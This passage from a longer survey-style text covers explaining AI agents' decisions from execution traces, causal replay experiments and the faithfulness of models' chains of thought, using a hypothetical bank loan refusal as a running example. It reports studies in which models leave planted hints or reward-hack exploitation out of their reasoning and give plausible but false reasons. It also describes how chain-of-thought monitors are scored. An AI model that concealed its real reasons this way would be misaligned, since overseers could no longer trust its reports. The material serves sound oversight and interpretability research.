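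The bank has to rerun the decision to find out. A log can score 100% on record fidelity and still lack what a rerun needs, because the measure counts only the fields required to reconstruct an action's outward effect. For the approval request, these might be the proposal, the employee's answer and the time. A rerun needs the exact prompt at that step, the model's version and settings, and the results of earlier tool calls. It also needs access to the same version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the bank can test only its successor, which may treat the score and the address differently.

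## Explaining agents from their traces: controlled experiments

Even with a complete log of the loan refusal, a person or a program still has to pick out the entries that matter and explain how they led to the refusal. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but they have meant different things by a "correct" explanation.

An explanation has *trace-faithfulness* if it agrees with the execution trace, which means that everything it reports did happen and nothing important is missing. It has *causal faithfulness* if the factors it names actually made the difference. The claim that the agent refused because of the score of 588 implies that

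$$P(\text{refuse} \mid do(\text{score}=588)) > P(\text{refuse} \mid do(\text{score}=s'))$$

for some higher score $s'$. Here $do$ means that somebody sets the score to that value and runs the agent again, rather than comparing different applicants who happen to have those scores.

The explanation "The agent fetched a score of 588, read a policy with a minimum of 600 and proposed a refusal" is trace-faithful whether the agent used the score rule or the postcode rule. Adding "because of the score" makes a causal claim, which the trace cannot confirm. Most experiments measure trace-faithfulness, because people can judge it by reading.

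### Checking runs for typical faults

Chaduvula and colleagues tested their view that traces explain agents better than feature attribution does. They began with ordinary prediction and trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, to tell advertisements for IT jobs from other advertisements. They then altered the data slightly and checked whether the same words still ranked as most important. The logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61, where 1 means an identical ranking.

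For agents, they used TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer under an airline's rules. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 tasks. GPT-5 then read each trace, without access to the official result, and flagged six kinds of fault:

| Fault | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% |
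| Actions out of line with the request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |

State tracking is inconsistent when the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the facts. The loan agent would have this fault if it carried on as though the income records had arrived. Runs flagged for this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

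These percentages do not match the paper's count of 28 successes and 22 failures. 52.6% is 10 out of 19 and 19.4% is 6 out of 31, and every other percentage in the table also fits 19 failures and 31 successes. The paper does not explain the difference of three runs. With 19 failures and 31 successes, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one for state tracking about 3% of the time. Because the study looked for six kinds of fault, the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance could be as high as 16%.

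The comparison with feature attribution is weaker still, because Chaduvula and colleagues never applied attribution to the agent. They reduced each run to its six flags, trained a small logistic regression to predict success from them, and used SHAP to explain the regression. SHAP ranked the flag for actions out of line with the request first and the flag for state tracking second. They conclude that attribution can summarise many runs but cannot find where one run went wrong. But the six flags contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have used them to find where a run went wrong.

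Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that using an AI judge introduces subjectivity. A flag might mark the cause of a failure, a consequence of it, or just a long and difficult run. They also tested a web-browsing agent, but it succeeded in only two of 33 tasks, too few to compare successes with failures.

### From a trace to a written explanation

A list of faults might help a developer, but a customer needs an account of what happened. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that writes such accounts in five stages:

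1. A language model divides the user's goal into requirements that somebody could check separately.
2. For each step of the run, the model proposes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, which they call the agent's commitment. It also proposes evidence for the requirement and cites the trace entries that contain it.
3. Ordinary code checks that each cited entry exists and is of the right kind, and discards any proposal that fails.
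4. The code compares commitments with evidence and labels each requirement. The result is a structured report.
5. A language model turns the report into prose and may use only what the report contains.

The system treats evidence as *internal* if it comes from the agent's own text, including what the agent sends to its tools, and as *external* if a tool returned it. Commitment, internal evidence and external evidence can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. In four of them, the agent's behaviour doesn't match the evidence. A requirement is "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as settled without any evidence. In the other three, the agent treats a requirement as open although its own text, a tool result or both have already settled it.

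Applied to the loan refusal, the scheme might produce these labels:

| Requirement | Agent treats it as settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with the minimum | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Confirm the applicant's income | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Obtain approval for a refusal | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |

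The second row highlights the failed query, which a short summary could easily omit. The bank might object that the income no longer mattered once the score had ruled out the loan. A reviewer cannot settle that objection from the label alone, but can use the label to find what to investigate.

The scheme is weak where the agent's own words are the only evidence. If the agent had written "income confirmed" after the failed query, the label could have changed from "ungrounded" to "self grounded", which counts as a match.

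Vineis and colleagues ran the system on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of the traces, a human annotator wrote a structured report. The system's reports got 81.6% of the requirements right, averaged over the traces, while the same language model got 6.1% right when it had to fill in the whole report from a single prompt. One wrong evidence reference was enough to make an entry count as an error, and 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero. The system averaged 90.4% on traces from one agent but 64.4% on traces from TRAIL, an existing collection.

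Human raters then compared the system's prose with accounts the model wrote directly from the raw trace. They found the system's version more faithful to the trace in 20 of 26 pairs and equally faithful in the other six. For 99 of the 548 traces, the model produced no direct account in 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace was too long for its context window.

An AI judge was much less critical than the human raters. In the sample that both rated, the humans approved of the overall quality of 97% of the system's accounts and 22% of the direct ones, while the AI judge approved of 91% and 83%. It flagged only 11 of the 33 accounts that the humans rated poorly. It did better when it could compare an account with the system's structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 accounts that the humans judged unfaithful to the trace. The judge's leniency is a reason for caution about the GPT-5 flags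 in the airline study, for which there were no human labels.

The human sample covers only 12 questions, and all the tasks were question answering, where each requirement is fairly clear. The experiment also never changed an input to see whether the agent would act differently, so it did not test causal faithfulness.

### Tracing one action to its source

An auditor may want the answer to one question rather than an account of the whole run. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks which rule allowed the cancellation will find the answer in the airline's policy, but one who asks where the reservation number came from will find it in the customer's message. A method that looks for the single most important part of the history cannot answer both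 questions.

The A3Bench benchmark contains 1,396 questions about recorded runs. The questions ask which rule an action was based on, where a value came from, how an error spread or what led to unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 proposed answers, which human reviewers checked and refined. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the answers they both examined.

Their own method applies feature attribution to the agent's real history, which the airline study did not try. Because auditors often have no access to the acting model's weights, the method uses a small open-weight model as a proxy. The proxy receives the history and a choice between the agent's actual action and an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as a cancellation without that reservation number. Let $J$ measure how strongly the proxy favours the actual action. Each token $i$ in the history then receives the weight

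$$w_i = \|\nabla_{e_i} J\|_1 \, e^{R_i/\tau}$$

The first factor measures how sensitive $J$ is to small changes in $e_i$, the list of numbers that represents the token. $R_i$ is the token's similarity to the auditor's question, and $\tau$ sets how much this similarity counts. The method ranks the steps by combining the weights of the tokens in each one. It does this with three proxies, and if their top-ranked steps differ, a language model chooses among their leading candidates.

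On Liu and colleagues' 1,041 held-out test questions, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, so an auditor who relied on it would start from the wrong source more than a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they asked directly, was right 60.4% of the time. Both recovered the exact chain of steps between source and action in about 30% of cases.

Even a correct answer is about the visible history, and Liu and colleagues distinguish it from causal attribution inside the acting model. In their results, some proxies ranked the correct sources higher than the acting model did when it served as the proxy. This makes sense if the benchmark measures which documents justify the action, but would be strange if it measured what had influenced the acting model. A proxy might point to the score of 588 because it is the obvious basis for a refusal, even if the address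 had led the bank's agent to refuse.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) leaves more of the search to a human reviewer. A program copies the records of a coding agent's session, and a language model groups and links them in a graph. The links have names such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports", so a reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final answer and work back to the evidence. In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After its tests passed, the agent examined how the library handled missing nodes, corrected the function and added another test. The final answer mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour.

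Kim and colleagues present two examples but no controlled comparison, so it is unknown whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than with an ordinary log. The copied records are exact, but the model may have linked them incorrectly, so Kim and colleagues keep the records visible next to the graph.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Much research on traces is about failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the usual task as finding the earliest step whose error caused a run to fail. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a method identifies exactly that step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies a step taken by the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run.

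Two benchmarks from 2025 are widely used. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, and each run is labelled with its decisive error, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). An algorithm designed some of the groups, and people designed the rest. TRAIL contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. Its strictest measure requires a model to identify both the location and the category of an error, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Vineis and colleagues cite TRAIL as evidence that leading models could not reliably find and diagnose errors in traces.

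Early results on Who&When were poor. Liu and colleagues set their method beside published results for GPT-4o, using the same test runs:

| Procedure | Step accuracy, algorithm-designed groups | Step accuracy, hand-designed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole transcript at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o judges one step after another | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o repeatedly halves the transcript | 16.6% | 6.9% |
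| Liu and colleagues' method | 23.8% | 15.5% |

Every GPT-4o procedure did worse than a random guess on the runs by algorithm-designed groups. On the hand-designed part, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions were more than 30 steps away from the labelled error, which makes them of little use to a developer trying to find it.

Specialised methods have since done better. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34.1% accuracy across its benchmark suite, compared with 25.7% for asking the same model directly. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claimed the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. It too found that methods identify the right step much less often than the right agent.

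The labels may also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a collection of failed customer-service runs and found that a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these runs, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a person. No earlier action had made the goal unreachable, so the label marked the point where the agent gave up.

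They then looked for an action after which the correct steps could no longer achieve the goal. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They therefore propose reporting a method's lift:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best rule based on position alone}$$

A method with 80% accuracy is much less impressive if always naming the last step would have achieved 78%. The methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested did no better than this baseline on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat it on other data. If an agent abandons an application after a failed query, an explanation that names one decisive mistake may be more precise than is justified by the facts.

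Sometimes the visible text doesn't show that a run has failed. Naagarajan and Streif measured how well different signals separated failures from successes. Each signal's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. A language model that judged the transcripts scored 0.43. Comparing a run's text with the text of successful runs scored 0.55, and comparing the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs scored 0.79.

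This supports looking inside the model, because the activations contained information about failure that these readings of the text missed. But the activations provided only a warning, with no reason for the failure. On failures without any tool error, the score fell to 0.62.

### Replaying a run with something changed

A causal claim about an agent's run requires an experiment on that run. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns the later steps to find replacements that make it succeed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that point. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes a step and compares the distribution of outcomes over many new runs. In a synthetic test where two steps were jointly responsible by design, the method assigned them credit of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost none. The test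 used small artificial models, so it shows that the calculation works but not how well the method would work on real agents.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to score explanations of agents' failures. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and damage reports in the simulated back office of an online shop. For each of 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, another model read the trace and proposed one replacement action at one step. A program restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. It also did this five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, which they call causal repair, is

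$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{successes with the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

Without the placebo, an explanation would get credit whenever the agent happened to succeed on a second attempt. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average gain, 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the shortcut that works on many labelled failures did not work here.

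The experiment is much better evidence of causal understanding than agreement with a label, but Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without addressing the original cause. For example, if an intake agent's summary had left out the applicant's second income, a new query to the income records might correct the outcome even though the mistake was in the summary.

Skill at explaining failures also did not always carry over to preventing them. In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest of five models at this task, although it was among the best at explaining failures afterwards.

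### The loan refusal, run again

The bank can use the same approach to test whether the score caused its refusal. It sets up a copy of the agent that cannot send letters, changes the score returned at step 1, and records whether the agent proposes a refusal. One run with each score is not enough. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes of its own examples that a single pair of runs does not establish what an action contributed.

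Suppose the bank runs the agent 50 times with the original score of 588 and 50 times with a score of 612. The agent proposes a refusal in 45 of the runs at 588 and in 20 of the runs at 612. The difference and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{45}{50}-\frac{20}{50}=0.50, \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{50}}\approx 0.081$$

The 95% interval is $\hat d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$, or about 0.50 ± 0.16. The true difference probably lies between 0.34 and 0.66, so the score clearly matters.

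If the true refusal rates were 90% at a score of 588 and 40% at 612, one run at each score would give a refusal at 588 and none at 612 only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). With five runs at each score, the interval for the difference between the rates would be about ±0.50, too wide to conclude much about one applicant. Five runs were enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over 62 failures and had excluded runs whose outcome changed too often on replay.

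The policy's minimum cannot explain the 20 refusals at 612. They need another cause, and the trace suggests two candidates: the missing income records and the applicant's postcode. The bank can change these one at a time. The results might be:

| Score | Postcode on the list? | Income records | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | Yes | Missing | 45 |
| 612 | Yes | Missing | 20 |
| 612 | No | Missing | 18 |
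| 612 | Yes | Available, income sufficient | 4 |

Supplying the income records reduces the refusal rate by 0.32 ± 0.16, so the missing records account for many of the remaining refusals. Changing the postcode reduces the rate by 0.04 ± 0.19. This is no evidence that the postcode matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because the interval includes reductions of up to 0.23. About 1,000 runs with each postcode would narrow the interval to ±0.04.

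If the applicant's income records were still missing, a letter telling her that a score of 612 would have got her the loan would be wrong about 40% of the time. It would be better to tell her that her low score was the main reason for the refusal and that, without income records, the bank might have refused her even with a higher score. The trace recorded the low score and the missing records, but only the reruns showed how much each one mattered.

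Where the bank makes the change also matters. If it changes the score at step 1, the agent can act differently in every later step, as it might for a real applicant with that score. If the bank changes only the number in the prompt just before the agent proposes a refusal, it tests that one choice and needs less computing. But the agent may have already written "588 is below the minimum" earlier. The edited prompt would then contradict itself, and the agent's response might be poor evidence of how it treats applicants who really have a score of 612.

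Repeated runs can be used to estimate how often the agent refuses under given conditions, but not what would have happened in the applicant's own run if the conditions had been different. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to address this. A model chooses each token partly at random, and one way to do so is to add a random number to each candidate's score and take the highest. If the operator stores these random numbers, it can change the prompt and replay the run with the same numbers. Customers of hosted models normally can't do this. Events outside the model also involve chance, which the paper's method has to infer from the trace.

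### When exact replay is impossible

Canale and Soulis could restore each state exactly because their online shop was a simulation in which the same action always had the same result. Before each intervention, their program repeated all the earlier actions and checked that every result matched the original. But a bank's systems keep changing. The credit agency may have updated the applicant's file, and the income database that failed on the day of the refusal may be working again. If the bank then replayed the run, the income query would succeed, and the bank might mistake the effect of the recovered records for an effect of the higher score.

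The bank can avoid this by giving the agent the recorded results instead of live ones. That works until the agent does something it did not do the first time. With a score of 612, it might ask for the applicant's bank statements, and the log has no result for that request. The bank would have to fetch the current statements or make up plausible ones, and either could affect the outcome. The employee's approval is even harder to repeat, since she may remember the case. The bank could leave her out by stopping each run when the agent proposes a refusal, but the experiment would then explain only the agent's part in the decision.

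The bank should always include runs with nothing changed, for the same reason that Canale and Soulis used a placebo. After a model update, however, these runs show only how the new version behaves. Suppose the new version refuses the original application in only 10 of 50 unchanged runs. The old version may have refused it just as rarely, which would make the original refusal an unlucky result, or it may have refused it nearly every time. The bank cannot tell which, because it has only one run from the old version.

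Running the tests soon after the decision, while the same model is still available, would solve this problem. But testing the four versions in the table took 200 runs for one applicant, so a bank would probably run the tests only for disputed refusals and a sample of the others. Asking the agent why it refused would take far less computation, but the bank would need to be able to rely on the answer.

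## Does the agent's own account state its real reasons? Experiments on models

The bank may have two accounts of the refusal from the agent itself: the chain of thought it wrote before asking for approval, if the log kept it, and the answer it writes when somebody asks afterwards. The model composes that answer anew from whatever parts of the trace the harness puts in its prompt. If the bank has switched models since the refusal, the new model will be explaining a decision it did not make.

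Researchers test the faithfulness of such self-reports in three ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it, they compare the model's account with its internal computation, or they measure whether the account helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced planted hints in 2023. Some prompts contained an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models generally gave other reasons for the answer the hint favored.

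Later experiments mostly follow one procedure. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count it as influenced and read its chain of thought. The result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

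Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, disclose a hint's influence more often than older models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported lower rates. Across six kinds of hint, R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

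Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the hosted version of R1 may have changed. The rate depends heavily on the judge. On the same 10,276 influenced answers, one judge found acknowledgements in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. A bank therefore cannot apply a model's published acknowledgement rate to its own agent.

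The kind of hint mattered too:

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were most likely to mention hints that suggested cheating and least likely to mention hints about the models' own supposed earlier answers. An agent with a memory regularly encounters the second kind of hint. If the loan agent had saved a note that it refused this applicant last year, the note could influence the new decision without appearing among the reasons it gives.

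Young also searched for keywords separately in the chains of thought and in the final answers. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. However, the prompts asked the models to select an answer, not to list what had influenced them, so leaving the hint out of a short answer isn't necessarily suppression. Either way, a bank that drafts its refusal letters from the agent's final message could lose information that was in the chain of thought.

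Models also give wrong reasons when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that used different lines of reasoning to support the same answer to logically contradictory questions. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

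This is worse than an omission because the model gave a plausible reason that was not the main one. A reviewer who saw only the transcript would have had no cause to doubt it.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's message, whereas the loan agent gets the score and the policy from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also contained a cue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues stated those views outright, while others were raw emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer them.

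They counted an acknowledgement only if the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue, and $V$ is the share of those answers with a recorded decision, then the share that follow the cue silently is

$$U = F(1-V)$$

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

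All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the wording was identical; $U$ was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

Coincidence may explain part of the gap. Each question had two sides, and 43% to 58% of the answers in each condition matched the planted preference. Some matches were probably coincidences, in which case the model had no tailoring to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm side without a cue. But if cues from tools influence answers less, a larger share of the matches in the tool condition would be coincidences, and the models would seem less open than they were. The experiment also supplied the tool call, so it did not test an agent that had chosen the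 tool itself.

Instructing the bank's agent to name its sources may not make it equally open about all of them. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute each relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. The gap in openness between cues from tools and cues in user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

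Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. With the chain of thought, it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where 50% is chance. Access to the chain of thought raised this rate by one or two percentage points for cues in user messages and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points in every condition. For this task, the chain of thought added little to what a capable reader could already see in the context and the answer.

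### Comparing the account with the computation

Planting a hint tests whether the model mentions one known influence. To check the model's account of *how* it reached its answer, researchers have to examine its internal computation. The best-known example is from 2025 work on attribution graphs by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens. The graph instead showed that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95.

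The model had presumably learned to describe addition from human explanations and to do addition in a different way, and nothing in its training forced its description to match its method. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues among the evidence that self-reports are unreliable.

If the loan agent writes that 588 is less than 600, the bank needs to know only whether that comparison affected the refusal for a functional explanation, not how the network compares two numbers. In the addition example, the model misdescribed its method but correctly identified the numbers it had added. The *Phineas and Ferb* example is more troubling for the bank because the model misidentified the factor that mattered.

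Other researchers test whether models have any access to their own internal states. In concept injection, they add a pattern of activations that represents some idea, such as writing in capital letters, and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they added the pattern themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a correct report as introspective only if the injected state caused it, the model did not infer the state by reading its own output, and the model registered the state before describing it. The paper concludes that models can produce such reports but do so inconsistently.

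*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the causal part of this claim. The researchers changed the model's activations at one of several positions without changing the visible text, and identified internal components that affected whether and where the model reported a change. By contrast, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain. The state affected the model's behaviour, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. But in their tests, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

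Researchers also disagree about what a positive result means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model would first have to learn to translate them. That alone could make a model better than others at describing its own activations, without anything like human introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

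Even reliable introspection of this kind would not be enough to explain the refusal in the loan case. A model could report that a representation of the address was active and still not know whether that representation contributed to the refusal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in a simple grid world could hold the relevant information internally and still act badly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that an agent's need for a tool could be decoded from its activations in cases where it failed to call one.

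### Whether the written reasons drive the action

The chain of thought is also part of the prompt for everything the model writes next, so it can itself be a cause of what the model does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that control vehicles and robots, sets the strict standard that the observation must lead to the action through the written reasoning. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in that reasoning, the vehicle must turn right.

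Agents partly meet this standard. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave an agent 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for one of them. The agent followed the argument 81.75% of the time, which fell to 28.25% after it was trained to evaluate actions. In the grid world, editing the reasoning text strongly redirected the agents' preferences, while editing an internal representation that predicted decisiveness had much less effect. But the preferences had usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so the later reasoning may contribute little to the choice.

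These results suggest that the chain of thought affects the agent's decisions, but they don't show that it includes everything that affects them. Suppose the applicant's postcode made the loan agent more likely to write "the score is too low", and that sentence then made it more likely to refuse. The sentence would be a real cause of the refusal, and deleting it might change the outcome, but it wouldn't reveal the postcode's influence.

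The training result also points to a trade-off. An agent that ignores bad arguments is safer, but its operator can be less sure that its written arguments determine its actions. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory. A later step may then treat an invented reason as an established fact.

### Predicting the model's next decision

If the agent's account of its reasons is right, it should help somebody predict how the agent will treat a slightly different application. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees the model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar one, once without the model's explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as the normalised simulatability gain:

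$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the share of correct predictions. If an observer predicts the loan agent's decisions correctly 80% of the time without its explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the observer's errors removed. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and whether an employee would resign. The cases in a pair came from real data and generally differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model tested, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 6% on moral dilemmas and almost 43% on diabetes.

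This is the best evidence in favour of self-reports, but most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
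| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. An observer seems to learn, in large part, how a language model would sensibly justify that answer.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. With the sexes reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. In the income task, however, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when other details did. They were more common when education or occupation changed, perhaps because the models had difficulty describing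 how they weighed the most relevant facts.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that self-explanations helped observers, both people and language models, predict a model's behavior. The size of the benefit depended on the observer's ability and on how the researchers altered the questions. Explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger model could already predict many answers without them.

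Karvonen and colleagues chose harder cases and got a negative result. Their program sampled 30 responses to each of many real prompts, picked out surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

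For behaviour like this, the two tested models' explanations did not help any of five observers predict which edits would matter. Training the models on the program's findings made their explanations more specific and confident, but often wrong. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access, since a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data. Three tools that read the model's activations did not improve predictions either.

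The two sets of results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues used short, structured descriptions and ordinary decisions, where a sensible reason is often the right one. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that nobody would expect. Most loan applications resemble the cases Mayne and colleagues used, so the agent's explanations may well help the bank predict its routine decisions, but a disputed refusal is more likely to resemble the cases Karvonen and colleagues selected.

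Training could narrow the gap between a model's stated and real reasons, but success on planted hints is a poor guide to success elsewhere. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets an observer predict its answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions. They trained models to predict the effect of prompt edits instead. That training carried over better to new settings, but it produced yes-or-no predictions rather than explanations that an applicant could read.

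### When the model has to write its working down

Some researchers think that faithfulness is the wrong standard for safety work. A monitor does not need a complete account of the computation if the chain of thought usually contains signs of the behaviour it is looking for. Young attributes this view to Baker and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative despite being unfaithful. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can detect such behaviour. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), researchers test it by making a change that alters the model's answer and checking whether a monitor notices the influence. The usual score is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

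$$g^2 = \text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers correctly cleared}$$

A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9).

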